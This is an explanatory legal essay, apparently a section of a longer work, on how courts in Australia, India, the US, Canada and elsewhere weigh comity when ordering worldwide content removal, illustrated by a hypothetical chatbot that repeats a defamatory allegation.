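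A worldwide order gives the provider more equivalent statements to recognize. A layperson in Vienna can tell at first glance whether a German sentence repeats a German insult, but probably not whether a Thai one does. The provider would need a filter that recognizes the bribery allegation in every language the chatbot writes, and the filter's mistakes would affect readers in more countries than under an order limited to A. If it wrongly blocked the news that a court cleared the woman, readers in B would miss that news as well as readers in A, even though the original allegation is legal in B.

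## Comity, and how Australian and Indian courts weighed it

Nobody represents readers in B when a court in A hears the woman's case. A judge can still consider those readers by applying comity, but judges disagree about how far comity should restrain a court.

### What comity means

The standard American definition of comity comes from *Hilton v. Guyot* (1895). The liquidator of a French firm had won a judgment in Paris against two New York merchants and wanted American courts to enforce it without retrying the dispute. The US Supreme Court defined comity as the recognition a nation gives, within its own territory, to another nation's laws, executive acts and court decisions. The nation considers international duty and convenience, and the rights of its own citizens and of others its laws protect. By five votes to four, the Court declined to treat the French judgment as conclusive, because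 a French court would not have treated an American one that way.

The Court placed comity somewhere between an absolute obligation and "mere courtesy and good will". The rule that keeps A's police out of a data center in B is an absolute obligation. A judge who gives comity too little weight usually breaks no such rule, though courts in B may then refuse to help. Comity is still more than courtesy, because judges use it to interpret statutes and to decide whether to grant an order. It is also separate from whether the court has power over the company. A court without that power can't make the order at all, so the question of comity doesn't arise.

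*Hilton* concerned a foreign judgment that already existed. A court considering a worldwide order has to think about other states' laws and interests in advance. For that, American lawyers long used eight factors from the Restatement (Third) of 1987, which were meant to show whether it is reasonable for a state to regulate an activity with foreign connections:

- how far the activity takes place in that state, or has substantial, direct and foreseeable effects there
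- the state's ties, such as nationality, residence or business, to the person responsible or the people it wants to protect
- the kind of activity, how much the regulation matters to the state, and how widely other states regulate such things
- the justified expectations that the regulation might protect or hurt
- the importance of the regulation to the international political, legal or economic system
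- how well the regulation fits the traditions of that system
- another state's interest in regulating the activity
- the likelihood of a conflict with another state's regulation

The 1987 edition presented this weighing as a requirement of international law. The Restatement (Fourth) of 2018 dropped that position, finding that states did not generally treat case-by-case weighing as a duty. American courts can still show similar restraint, as a matter of comity, when they interpret statutes.

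For the woman in A, the first two factors support an order covering answers that people read in A. Whether the order should also cover answers read in B is harder to decide, because the last two factors conflict. B has an interest in what its own residents may read, but it probably has no law requiring the chatbot to repeat the allegation.

### Conflict with a foreign law, or access to lawful content

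Much of the disagreement between courts is about which of those two factors should count. In the conflict version of comity, the company has to name a foreign law it would break by obeying the order. Justice Smith applied this version when Google went back to the British Columbia court in 2018. In the access version, the court should hold back whenever an order would take lawful material away from people in other countries, even if the company could obey without breaking any law.

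Under the conflict version of comity, a judge has something definite to check, and a company can't use foreign readers as an excuse to protect its own business. But this version almost never helps those readers, and it didn't in Google's case.

The access version helps them, but it could rule out too much. Nearly every worldwide order removes something that is legal somewhere, so a judge who applied this version without exceptions would hardly ever issue such an order. The natural exception is material that almost every country bans, such as child sexual abuse images. The majority in the Canadian Google case relied on a similar idea about pirated products. Defamation fits this exception much less well, because countries differ on what a speaker has to prove.

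### The stabbing video on X

An Australian judge had to choose between the two versions in 2024. On 15 April, an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon at a church in Wakeley, a Sydney suburb, and an 11-second video of the attack spread online. The next day the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, sent X a removal notice listing 65 posts. Meta and Reddit took the video off their platforms altogether, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Applicants submissions Interlocutory Hearing*. X agreed only to geoblock the posts in Australia.

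The Commissioner considered this insufficient because the many Australians who use VPNs could still watch the video. On 22 April the Federal Court ordered X to temporarily hide the posts from all its users. Justice Kennett, who had made that order, refused to extend it on 13 May in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024).

The Online Safety Act required X to take "all reasonable steps to ensure the removal" of the video, and it defined removal as making material inaccessible to users in Australia. Svantesson had argued a week earlier that a geoblock met this definition, just as a locked door is still locked even if someone can break it open. Kennett held that the definition covered everyone physically in Australia, including people using VPNs, so the geoblock had not fully removed the video. Neither side disputed that only a worldwide measure would do so.

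The case then depended on the word "reasonable". Kennett asked what it was reasonable to require of X, taking into account the expense, the technical difficulty, the time allowed and the other interests affected. Whether X could reasonably have chosen to delete the posts was "not the test", he wrote, although he had no doubt that it could have. Other platforms had done so, and deleting them would not have broken any US law.

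Kennett gave those other interests decisive weight. On the Commissioner's reading, an Australian official would determine what social media users worldwide could see, even if the material was not Australian. Kennett thought this would clash with comity "in a fundamental manner", because each country's government ordinarily decides what X may show users there.

X would therefore have lost under the conflict version, because it could not identify a foreign law it would break by complying. It won because Kennett applied something close to the access version, although he was protecting the authority of foreign governments more than the rights of foreign viewers, and he did not ask whether anyone abroad benefited from watching the stabbing. Svantesson thought that the footage had no free speech value and that X should have deleted it voluntarily, but he still believed that an Australian court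 needed a clear and convincing reason to override foreigners' right to watch it. Those views are compatible because comity concerns who gets to decide, whatever the quality of the material.

Comity mattered in the case because Australian courts interpret statutes on the presumption that Parliament, when it uses general words, does not mean to regulate matters that properly belong to another state. The Online Safety Act expressly covered conduct outside Australia, but Kennett held that this did not settle how much X had to do. Parliament could give the Commissioner worldwide power if it said so clearly.

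Kennett presumed that the Australian legislature had meant to respect other countries. The word "reasonable" in the Australian statute made this easier because it let him consider their interests. British Columbia's tribunal, by contrast, later read its own statute literally in its dispute with X.

Kennett would have refused the order even if he had read the Act differently. It would have affected millions of people with no connection to the case, so he wanted strong prospects of success, strong evidence of harm and good reason to think the order would work. The video was still available on other platforms, although it was harder to find. Experts on both sides agreed that a US court would not enforce the order.

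His ruling is a limited precedent. He decided an interim application over a weekend, with little time to research the Act's history, which neither side had argued. The Commissioner dropped the Federal Court case in June 2024, so no trial or appeal tested the judge's reasoning.

Australian courts had earlier both refused and granted orders with worldwide effect. Svantesson describes a 1999 case in which Justice Simpson declined to restrain a defamatory internet publication, because the order would have imposed the defamation law of New South Wales on every other country. In 2017 Justice Pembroke ordered Twitter to remove a user's posts worldwide and to stop that user from ever posting again. He did not mention the international implications.

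### India's place-of-upload rule

The Delhi High Court heard much the same arguments about comity in 2019 and gave them far less weight. Swami Ramdev is a well-known yoga teacher who founded a group of businesses that includes Patanjali Ayurved. A judge had barred the publisher of *Godman to Tycoon*, a book about him, from selling it without deleting certain passages. Videos repeating the allegations in those passages then appeared online, and he and Patanjali sued Facebook, Google, YouTube and Twitter. The platforms were willing to block the listed links in India, but Ramdev wanted them blocked worldwide.

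*Swami Ramdev & Anr. versus Facebook, Inc. & Ors* (Justice Singh, 2019) records that Facebook conceded the court could make a worldwide order but argued that the court should be reluctant to do so. Facebook pointed out that American law places a much heavier burden on people who sue for defamation than British law does. It also noted that the book was still available abroad and that Ramdev had not shown that anyone outside India had watched the videos. Google added that his reputation was concentrated in India, so a geoblock protected him well enough.

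Singh relied mainly on section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A platform can lose this protection if it ignores a court order to remove unlawful material from the "computer resource" that holds it. The Act defines a computer resource to include a computer network. Singh reasoned that because a platform's network is global, the platform has to remove the material from all of it.

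She then ordered the platforms to remove videos worldwide if someone had uploaded them from an Indian IP address, the number that identifies a device's internet connection. They only had to geoblock the rest in India. She reasoned that someone who uploads unlawful material in India commits the unlawful act there, but if the upload took place abroad, the only unlawful act is the spread of the material within India.

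This shows other countries more respect than an unlimited worldwide order would. But Singh's other arguments don't fit the distinction she drew. She rejected geoblocking as too weak because people in India could use a VPN or visit a foreign version of the site, but they could reach a video uploaded in London the same way. Her reading of "computer resource" should also cover foreign uploads, since they sit on the same network. The best explanation for the distinction is that India may deal fully with wrongs committed on its own soil. Even then, a user in Delhi can easily get around it by using a VPN that makes the upload seem to come from London.

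Singh briefly weighed comity and free expression against privacy, reputation and national security. She called the balance hard to strike and said the court had to implement the statute. She also noted that platforms already remove material worldwide when it breaks their own rules, and saw no reason why court orders should have a narrower reach.

Kennett answered that point well when he refused to treat other platforms' voluntary removals as the test. A company that deletes a post under its own rules is making a choice about its own service, but when a court compels the deletion, one country makes that choice for users everywhere, which comity is meant to restrain. If Singh's rule had applied to the stabbing video, X would have had to find out where each of the 65 posts was uploaded and delete worldwide only those from Australia.

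Singh's ruling built on earlier Indian orders. In 2018 another judge of the same court backed an order for Google to remove a post worldwide, partly because the company had not denied that the post was uploaded from India. In September 2019 a judge ordered the removal of defamatory posts about the plaintiff, Subodh Gupta, without any geographical limit. India's Supreme Court had been more cautious in 1991, in a dispute over a credit in a film being shown only abroad. It limited its order to India because it could not ensure that anyone would obey it elsewhere. Singh took this to mean that courts had the power to make worldwide orders, even though the Supreme Court had decided against making one.

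### The unfinished appeal

Facebook appealed in October 2019. Bar and Bench reported that the two appeal judges admitted the case at once, remarking that no court had yet decided the issues. They refused to suspend Singh's order but ruled out contempt proceedings against Facebook in the meantime. Google and Twitter also appealed. In February 2025 the court postponed all three appeals until July because a lawyer was unavailable (Justice Palli, 2025, *Facebook, Inc vs Swami Ramdev & Ors*).

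The appeals were still undecided in February 2026, when Ramdev was back in court over unauthorized uses of his face and voice, including AI-generated material. In the Delhi High Court's *Swami Ramdev versus John Doe(s) and Ors* (2026), Meta argued that he could not get a worldwide block while the question was pending on appeal.

A few weeks later, another judge, Mini Pushkarna, accepted that reasoning in a suit by Himayani Puri, the daughter of an Indian government minister, over posts linking her to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Puri's lawyer argued that the court could order worldwide removal of anything uploaded from a device in India, while Meta's lawyer again pointed to the pending appeal, according to NDTV. Pushkarna limited her order to India for the time being, Scroll reported, and the case was due back in court in August. More than six years after Singh's ruling, the appeal was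 making judges more cautious about following it.

Even Pushkarna's order could have effects outside India. She told people who had uploaded the posts in India to remove them, and the platforms had to act only if the uploaders failed to do so within 24 hours. When users delete their own posts, the posts disappear everywhere, as Google's lawyer had told the court in Ramdev's 2019 case.

### Where a chatbot's answer is uploaded

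Suppose the provider trained its model in B and runs it on servers in C, and a user in A asks it about the woman. Singh's rule depends on where the upload took place, and there is an argument for each of the three countries.

Training in B put the allegation into the model. If training counts as the upload, the court in A can require only a local block, while courts in B can order a worldwide change. Only courts in the few countries where companies train large models could then order worldwide changes, and providers would have a reason to train where claimants rarely win.

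In a related dispute about training, the Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in the Delhi High Court. In July 2026 the court declined to grant interim relief, holding that storing ANI's news to train ChatGPT did not infringe copyright, according to Srivastava in *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news*. The court also ruled on whether Indian courts could hear the case, as the Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC's OpenAI-ANI ruling* (2026) explains. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since challenged part of the decision, asking the court on 21 November to hold that copyright law cannot cover training abroad. This challenge concerns what the law covers, not how far an order reaches. But if OpenAI wins, Indian claimants will probably have to base their cases more on what a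 model does in India than on how its developer trained it.

The servers in C matter because Singh gave Indian courts a second basis for worldwide orders, the presence of the data on a computer in India. A provider may run copies of the same weights in several countries, and under this reasoning each of those countries could issue a worldwide order. The provider could escape such orders by moving its servers, so countries that claimed this power might lose data centers.

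Treating the prompt from A as the upload seems to fit Singh's reasoning best, because she looked for the place where someone committed the unlawful act, and the sentence about the woman does not exist until someone asks for it. But on this reading the rule gives the court in A very little worldwide power. A chatbot's answer normally appears only to the person who asked, so removing an answer worldwide achieves about as much as filtering it in A. An answer to a user in Brazil would count as a foreign upload, which the provider would only have to block in A, where it would not normally appear. Worldwide removal would matter mainly when a user in A posts the answer online, and then the woman can take action against the site that carries the post.

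A court might also decide that section 79 does not apply to chatbots, because it protects companies that handle other people's information without selecting or modifying it, and a chatbot composes its own answers. Singh's argument about the "computer resource" would then lose its basis in the statute, but a court could still accept that a state may deal fully with wrongs committed on its territory.

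So for private answers, the Indian rule would lead to much the same result as Kennett's reasoning, under which a foreign company's dealings with foreign users are a matter for their own governments. The court in A could protect the woman from what the chatbot tells people in A, but if she is applying for jobs in B, she would have to ask a court there to stop it from repeating the allegation to employers in B.

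## What happens when another country refuses to honor the order

Suppose the court in A orders the provider to stop its chatbot from repeating the bribery allegation anywhere, and the provider ignores the order. If the provider has too little to lose in A for the court to force it to comply, the woman has to ask the courts in B to enforce the order.

A country can often make a foreign company comply by putting pressure on it within its own borders. In 2024, X refused to obey orders from Brazil's Supreme Court, so Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on the court, had Brazilian networks block the service. He also ordered money taken from the Brazilian accounts of X and of Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Within weeks, and without any American court enforcing the orders, X paid its fines, appointed a legal representative in Brazil and got its Brazilian users back.

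When the woman needs the courts in B, they must decide whether to recognize the foreign judgment and whether to enforce it. Recognition means accepting that the judgment settled the dispute, so nobody has to argue it again. Enforcement means using B's own officers and penalties to make the provider comply.

In the United States, whether a court recognizes a foreign order against a California-based provider depends partly on what the foreign court ordered. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) explains the general rules. A California statute presumes that courts will recognize most foreign money judgments unless the losing side proves an exception. An order to do something, such as change a chatbot, falls outside that statute, so the court decides under comity whether to recognize it. The court must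 refuse if the foreign court had no power over the company or the subject of the case, or denied the company a fair process. It may also refuse because of fraud, a conflicting judgment, a breach of the parties' agreement about where to sue, or a clash with American public policy.

Public policy is usually the obstacle for orders about speech, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much that other countries forbid.

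### Yahoo and the law against foreign libel judgments

Two French groups that campaign against antisemitism sued Yahoo in Paris in 2000, because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia for sale on its American auction site. Displaying such objects for sale was illegal in France. In November the court gave Yahoo three months to block access to the auctions from France, with a fine of 100,000 francs for each day it was late. Experts had told the judge that Yahoo could identify about 70 percent of French users by their IP addresses.

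The French judge had asked for a local block, but in January 2001 Yahoo announced a ban on most Nazi items for all its users. It denied that the French order was the reason. Yahoo had also asked a federal court in California to declare the order unenforceable in the United States. Judge Jeremy Fogel did so in November 2001 on First Amendment grounds.

In January 2006 a federal appeals court overturned that ruling and dismissed Yahoo's case by six votes to five, though the six judges disagreed on why. Three thought the California court had no power over the French groups. The other three thought the dispute was premature, because Yahoo's new policy already met most of the French demands and it was unclear whether France wanted anything more that would affect American readers. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case, so after more than five years Yahoo still had no binding answer to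 its question.

Congress answered part of this question in 2010, for defamation only. American writers had complained about "libel tourism", in which people sued them in countries where claimants win more easily. The best-known case was against Rachel Ehrenfeld, an American whose book accused a Saudi businessman of financing terrorism. He sued her in London, where buyers had ordered 23 copies, and won by default.

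The SPEECH Act forbids American courts to recognize or enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or the claimant would have won under American law too. The foreign court's power over the defendant must also meet American constitutional standards. The person seeking enforcement has to prove all this. An American who has lost abroad can ask a court to declare the judgment unenforceable before the other side acts, which removes much of the difficulty that defeated Yahoo's case.

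If B is the United States, this Act is the woman's biggest obstacle. Under American law, a public figure who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. A chatbot's provider usually doesn't know about a particular sentence until somebody complains, so a public figure might win in A and still fail that test. A private person has a better chance, because American states can let her win by proving carelessness.

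The Act does not protect the provider's assets in A. It covers only orders based on claims about reputation, so Google needed a different argument against Equustek, whose case involved trade secrets.

### Google's American order against Equustek

ZwillGen's *What Google's Fight Against A Canadian Injunction Could Mean* (2017) presents Google's US lawsuit as a response to the Canadian judges' invitation to return with evidence of a conflict with foreign law. Google sued Equustek in California on 24 July 2017, less than four weeks after losing in Canada. It argued that the Canadian injunction violated the First Amendment, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act and international comity.

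Judge Edward Davila granted Google a preliminary injunction on 2 November. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunctive Relief* (2017) relies only on Section 230. In a footnote, Davila said he did not need to address the First Amendment or comity because Google was likely to win without them. Accounts of what he decided differ, and Proskauer (2017), for example, wrote of "a potential international comity showdown". People may remember a broader ruling because Davila wrote that the Canadian order "threatens free speech on the global internet", but he was describing the policy behind Section 230.

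Under Section 230, an online service cannot be treated as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Davila found that Google met the three requirements: Google runs an online service, Datalink provided the information, and the Canadian injunction treated Google as a publisher because it would make Google liable for failing to remove somebody else's material. On the third requirement, he relied on an earlier appeals court ruling that removing content is something publishers do.

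Equustek filed no opposition to Google's request, as *US Court Protects Google From Canadian Court's Delisting Order* (2017), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, also noted. Robert Angus, one of the defendants, faxed a letter saying that they would not defend the case and that the request was "unnecessary and unfair". Davila ignored it because he does not consider letters.

The US ruling stopped Equustek from enforcing the Canadian order in the United States, but Google had not been facing enforcement there and had been complying anyway. Google still had a business in British Columbia, and Justice Smith kept the injunction in force there the following April. Dechert's *US Court Shields Google from Canadian Court Order in Search Delisting Dispute* (2017) suggested that the US decision might matter again if someone tried to enforce European rulings against search engines in American courts.

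An AI provider would have trouble using the same argument. Davila accepted that Google's results only pointed to Datalink's websites and reproduced short extracts. The sentence about the woman in A comes from the provider's own model, so she could argue that nobody else provided it. The provider could still raise the First Amendment or comity, the two arguments Davila did not rule on.

### A California court's own worldwide order

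Davila had to deal with comity at length in 2025, when Google asked him to restrain a litigant all over the world.

In July 2020, Google closed the account of Tsargrad, a Russian media company whose parent company and indirect owner were under US sanctions. A month later Tsargrad sued Google in Russia, although Google's terms of service required such disputes to go to courts in Santa Clara County, California. Tsargrad relied on a Russian law that gives Russian courts exclusive jurisdiction over disputes involving sanctioned parties and makes agreements to sue elsewhere unenforceable.

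The Russian court ordered Google to restore the account and imposed a compounding penalty. Together with similar penalties in other cases, it reportedly reached at least 20 decillion dollars, a two followed by 34 zeros. Tsargrad then sued to collect in nine other countries, according to Buxbaum (2025), in *U.S. Court Issues Worldwide Anti-Enforcement Injunction*. It filed the first case in Turkey in November 2023 but did not deliver the papers to Google until August 2024. Google sued in California less than three weeks later.

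Google wanted an anti-enforcement injunction, which forbids a party to enforce a foreign judgment. American courts have a fairly lenient test for the related anti-suit injunction, which stops someone from litigating a dispute in a foreign court. Davila decided that this test did not fit Google's request, because an anti-suit injunction settles which court should hear a private dispute, while enforcing a foreign judgment is a matter of public policy that each country should decide for itself rather than have one court decide for all of them.

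He therefore applied the ordinary, stricter test for preliminary injunctions, which asks about four things:

- whether Google was likely to win
- whether it would otherwise suffer harm that nobody could repair later
- whether fairness between the parties favored an injunction
- whether the public interest favored one

Google's claim was for breach of contract. The agreement to sue in California did not cover enforcing judgments, and Tsargrad had broken it years earlier, which would not normally justify an injunction against future conduct. Davila solved this by finding an unwritten term in the contract that barred a party from enforcing a judgment it had won by suing in the wrong place. Each new collection case was therefore a new breach, which also answered the complaint that Google had waited too long. Buxbaum notes that in earlier cases delay was one of the most common reasons courts refused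 such injunctions.

The harm was the time and money Google would spend defending itself in courts that it and Tsargrad had agreed to avoid. On fairness, Davila pointed to Tsargrad's statements, in which it called Google an "American monster" and announced a "global legal war".

Davila found that the public interest counted against Google, because comity weighed strongly against an injunction that would keep every other country's courts from applying their own rules to the Russian judgment. The injunction would bind only Tsargrad and not those courts, which made some difference, but it would still interfere with them indirectly. He granted it anyway on 31 March 2025, because he thought the evasion of American courts, the absurd size of the penalties and the vexatious campaign mattered more. Tsargrad may not start new collection cases anywhere outside Russia and has to ask for a pause in those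 already under way. Davila left Russia out because it would be "simply a bridge too far" to stop a Russian company from enforcing a Russian judgment in a Russian court.

Davila had protected Google from a worldwide Canadian order, and less than eight years later he issued a worldwide order in Google's favor. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because Tsargrad had accepted the authority of the California courts in Google's terms, whereas Google had never agreed to be bound by an order in Equustek's lawsuit. The injunction against Tsargrad also doesn't decide what anyone may read. It still takes a decision away from other countries' courts, and Davila's reasons for allowing this resemble the Canadian majority's. In both cases, the other side had dodged the proper court, and a narrower order would have let it carry on elsewhere.

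Davila's injunction against Tsargrad has the same weakness as other worldwide orders. Buxbaum calls it an open question what foreign courts will do if Tsargrad ignores the injunction. A Russian company with sanctioned owners may have little to lose in California. A Turkish judge could treat the order as a good reason to turn Tsargrad away, or as an attempt to tell Turkish courts which cases to hear. Silicon UK's *Google Wins UK Injunction To Halt Russian Enforcement Of Judgements* reports that High Court judge Andrew Henshaw in London also granted Google a permanent injunction against the enforcement of Russian judgments.

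Google also argued that obeying the Russian judgment would force it to break US sanctions law. Justice Smith had looked for this kind of direct conflict in the Canadian case and found none. Davila did not need to rule on Google's argument.

AI providers can put similar clauses in their terms, and these may restrain a user who sues in the wrong country. They are little use against the woman in A, who may never have opened an account with the provider. The sentence about her appeared in someone else's conversation. The clauses are also little use against a regulator, which has not signed the terms.

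### American retaliation against foreign regulators

From early 2025, the dispute over foreign speech orders moved beyond the enforcement of judgments. In February, President Trump's company Trump Media and the video platform Rumble sued Justice Moraes in federal court in Florida. He had ordered Rumble to close the account of a Brazilian commentator living in the United States, and the companies asked for an emergency order declaring his demands unenforceable in the United States.

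Judge Mary Scriven refused the companies' request on 25 February. She found that they did not have to obey Moraes's orders in the United States because he had not delivered them through the channels that treaties require, and that nobody had tried to enforce them there. By then Moraes had already told Brazilian networks to block Rumble, reasoning that a company serving Brazilians has to obey Brazilian courts and keep a representative in the country. Rumble could therefore keep operating in the United States without obeying the orders, but it was blocked in Brazil, much as the theory of enforcement would predict.

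Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, faced a similar challenge that August, when the forums 4chan and Kiwi Farms sued it in Washington. They argued that Ofcom's demands under the Online Safety Act violated the First Amendment and that an email from London could not bind an American company. 4chan has no offices or assets in Britain, but Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October for failing to answer requests for information.

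Ofcom defends its powers by saying that the Act covers foreign services only if they have links to the United Kingdom, such as a significant number of users there, and requires them to protect only those users. The European Commission similarly defends the EU's Digital Services Act as a set of rules for services offered in Europe that applies to European and American companies alike. By their own accounts, neither regulator is asking for worldwide removal. 4chan has a more basic objection, disputing whether a website that merely accepts British visitors has to answer to Ofcom at all.

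The US government worried that companies would voluntarily apply foreign rules to Americans. On 21 August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and X. He warned that censoring Americans or weakening their privacy to satisfy a foreign government might violate the ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which the FTC enforces. He specifically mentioned companies that might adopt one policy for all countries because it was simpler.

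This could change how a court applies comity. Justice Smith kept the Canadian injunction partly because no American law forbade Google to obey it. If Ferguson is right, a company could now name such a law, and the conflict would meet that judge's test. His argument is a stretch in many cases, since the ban concerns unfairness and deception, and a company that openly tells its users about a removal is hard to accuse of deceiving them. But the letter describes fairly well the position of a provider that runs one model for everybody, because retraining that model to satisfy A would give Americans A's version too.

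A service that can treat users differently by country could satisfy both Ofcom and the FTC, because Ofcom asks for protection in Britain and Ferguson objected to effects in America. Rumble maintained that Moraes's order covered the commentator's account for American viewers too. If so, Rumble could not have complied by applying the order only in Brazil.

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who demand that American platforms censor people. In July he revoked Moraes's visa, and the Treasury then imposed financial sanctions on Moraes, which it lifted in December. That month the State Department also barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had promoted the Digital Services Act, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse. The European Commission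 condemned the bans and said that Europe had a sovereign right to regulate its own market.

Some legislators wanted to go further. A bill in Congress, the No Censors on our Shores Act, would keep out or deport foreign officials who suppress speech that the First Amendment protects. In Wyoming, the proposed GRANITE Act would let people sue foreign governments over attempts to censor them. Federal law determines when foreign governments are immune from lawsuits in the United States, so a state could hardly make such a right effective by itself.

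None of these measures cancels a foreign order, but they make issuing one riskier, and the consequences may fall on an official or a campaigner rather than the state. In A, a judge deciding the woman's case against an American provider might have to consider visa restrictions as well as the law.

### Texas and a website run from Luxembourg

A state can bypass foreign courts by acting through a company within its jurisdiction that controls something the foreign business needs. Texas did this in June 2026 against a pornography site whose operator is in Luxembourg.

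Texas requires pornographic sites to check their visitors' ages, and the US Supreme Court upheld the law in June 2025. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, had sued Kick Online Entertainment, which runs motherless.com, in April 2024. The company never appeared, and a Texas court ruled against it by default and imposed penalties. It neither paid nor introduced age checks, according to Domain Brief's *Ein Gericht in Texas hat eine .com-Domain weltweit abschalten lassen*. Paxton then asked the court to seize the domain name.

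A district court in Travis County agreed and issued a writ of attachment, an order that seizes property to secure a debt. According to Domain Brief, the judge justified this partly by the company's location abroad, since Texas would otherwise probably never collect the money. FOX 7 Austin reported in *Texas court orders porn site to pay $9M bond to unlock domain* (2026) that the company must post a $9.14 million bond to get the domain back. McGrady (2026) writes in *Texas AG 'Locks' Motherless.com Domain Over AV Non-Compliance* that it must also introduce age checks for users in Texas, and Domain Brief adds that it must promise to pay the penalties.

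The writ went to Verisign, the Virginia company that runs the registry, or central list, of .com addresses. The site's owner had bought the address through Gransy, a Czech registrar, or domain name retailer. The court did not need Gransy's cooperation because a registry's settings override a registrar's, as BTW Media explains. Verisign removed the address from the .com system, and since June nobody in any country has been able to reach the site under that name.

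Texas law requires age checks only for visitors in Texas, and FOX 7 Austin notes that some other sites have blocked computers there instead of complying. But Verisign cannot switch off a .com address for one state, so a court enforcing a local rule also closed the address to people in Luxembourg and the Netherlands, where the site then had its servers. The court's power over the register achieved what a worldwide injunction against the operator could not have.

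The Dutch registry SIDN, which manages .nl addresses, criticized the case in November 2026. It argued that under American law, a state's courts do not have power over a website's operator just because people in that state can access the site. No judge examined the point because the company did not appear in court. The criticism is fair, though the company could have raised it by appearing. SIDN also has an interest, because it advises owners of .com addresses to register a .nl or .eu address as well, and it counts more than two million .com addresses in use in the Netherlands.

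Paxton's office has promised to use such writs again against companies "regardless of where" they are incorporated. That promise is hard to reconcile with Washington's complaints about foreign regulators. Ofcom says it wants 4chan to protect users in Britain, and the Texas court wanted age checks for users in Texas, but only the Texas order made a website unavailable to people elsewhere.

The method fails when the foreign business depends on companies outside the court's reach. When another American court ordered the transfer of domains belonging to the piracy site PornXP, the registries for .com and .org complied, but the site's .eu and .me addresses were still online afterwards, according to TorrentFreak's *Court Orders Porkbun and Other Registrars to Hand Over PornXP Domains*. The registry for .eu is linked to the European Commission, and the government of Montenegro sponsors .me.

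SIDN warned that Europeans depend in the same way on American cloud companies and on American networks that deliver web pages. AI providers depend on them even more, because running a large model takes a lot of computing power. If the provider in B rents its servers from a company in A, the court in A can order that company to stop serving it, without the courts in B deciding whether to recognize the order. The provider could open under a new web address within a day but would need much longer to find enough servers elsewhere.

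## The race-to-the-bottom argument, premise by premise

Texas was able to take a website offline worldwide because a company in Virginia controlled its address. Many countries have similar power over some company that people elsewhere depend on. Critics of worldwide orders fear that if enough countries use that power, people everywhere will have access only to what no country bans. They call this a race to the bottom.

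### Two opposite fears

"Race to the bottom" more often describes countries that loosen their rules to attract business. AI providers would then settle wherever courts and regulators ask the least of them. India's place-of-upload rule is an example of how this could start, since a provider might choose to train its models where claimants rarely win. Critics of worldwide orders fear the opposite, that the strictest speech rules will apply everywhere.

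Both things could happen at once, to different companies. A company with offices, customers and bank accounts in many countries has a lot to lose by ignoring their courts, so those courts can easily enforce strict rules against it. 4chan has nothing in Britain and can leave Ofcom's fine unpaid. Strict worldwide orders against the big chatbots might therefore push people who want the banned material towards small providers beyond the court's reach, or towards open-weight models. But a provider that wants paying customers in a country can't escape that country's courts so easily, as X found in Brazil.

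Maciej Szpunar, the advocate general advising the CJEU in the dispute between Google and the French data protection authority, gave the best-known warning about strict rules in January 2019. He reasoned that if an EU authority could order delisting worldwide, other countries could do the same under their own laws and keep people in the EU from information they were looking for. Search Engine Land quotes his conclusion that this risked "a race to the bottom, to the detriment of freedom of expression". A translation in Monckton Chambers' *Google v CNIL* (2019) has "the lowest common denominator", which describes the danger better because the bans in his scenario add up without the countries competing with each other. He did not rule out worldwide delisting, and Fortune (2019) quotes him as accepting that it might be required "in certain situations".

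Civil-liberties groups had made the same prediction in the Canadian case against Google. Dinah PoKempner, general counsel of Human Rights Watch, warned in the group's *Canada* (2017) that other countries might follow the Supreme Court's example "in ways that more obviously force Google to become the world's censor". The Canadian Civil Liberties Association had told the court that countries with less respect for free speech might try to limit what Canadians could read. It also feared forum shopping, in which claimants choose the court most willing to grant a worldwide order, even if the dispute has little to do with that country. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2016), an American digital rights group, called worldwide injunctions that restrain speech "anathema to judicial comity".

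The argument has four premises:

1. Other countries will copy a country that issues worldwide orders.
2. Providers will obey those orders.
3. Countries ban different things.
4. Orders limited to one country would protect people well enough.

If the last premise is false, a court might accept some loss of speech abroad as the price of protecting somebody at home.

### Whether other countries copy

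Judges do read each other's rulings on worldwide orders. *Content Take Downs on the World Wide Web*, by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, analyzes five leading cases, from Canada, France, Austria, Australia and India. In the Indian judgment, the latest of the five, Justice Singh discussed and relied on the other four. But not all five cases produced worldwide orders, since the French case went to the CJEU, which found no duty to delist worldwide.

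Courts have disagreed since then. Italy's Court of Cassation and British Columbia's tribunal endorsed worldwide removal, while France's Conseil d'État and Australia's Federal Court refused to require it, and an Indian judge limited an order to India until the appeal in Ramdev's case is decided. There seems to be no full count of such rulings. It is also hard to show that the courts that endorsed worldwide removal were copying Canada. The Italian judges relied on their own constitution, and the British Columbia tribunal decided that the principles of the Google case did not apply.

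The governments that critics worry about most may not need an example. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, received 294 orders from a Russian regulator in the first half of 2017, and the Canadian ruling came only two days before that period ended. A precedent from a democracy could still help such governments by making their demands harder to condemn. A Canadian diplomat who objected to a worldwide order from Russia would have to explain why a Canadian court may issue one.

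Governments have been asking for more removals. *Our Content Removal Transparency Report for January to June 2021* describes the highest volume of demands Google had received up to then, with Russia and India sending the most. Google's *Transparency Report* counts 489,007 requests from governments and courts since 2011, naming about 5.6 million items. Meta's restrictions based on local law rose 75 percent from the second half of 2021 to the first half of 2022 (Bloomberg Law, *Meta*, 2022).

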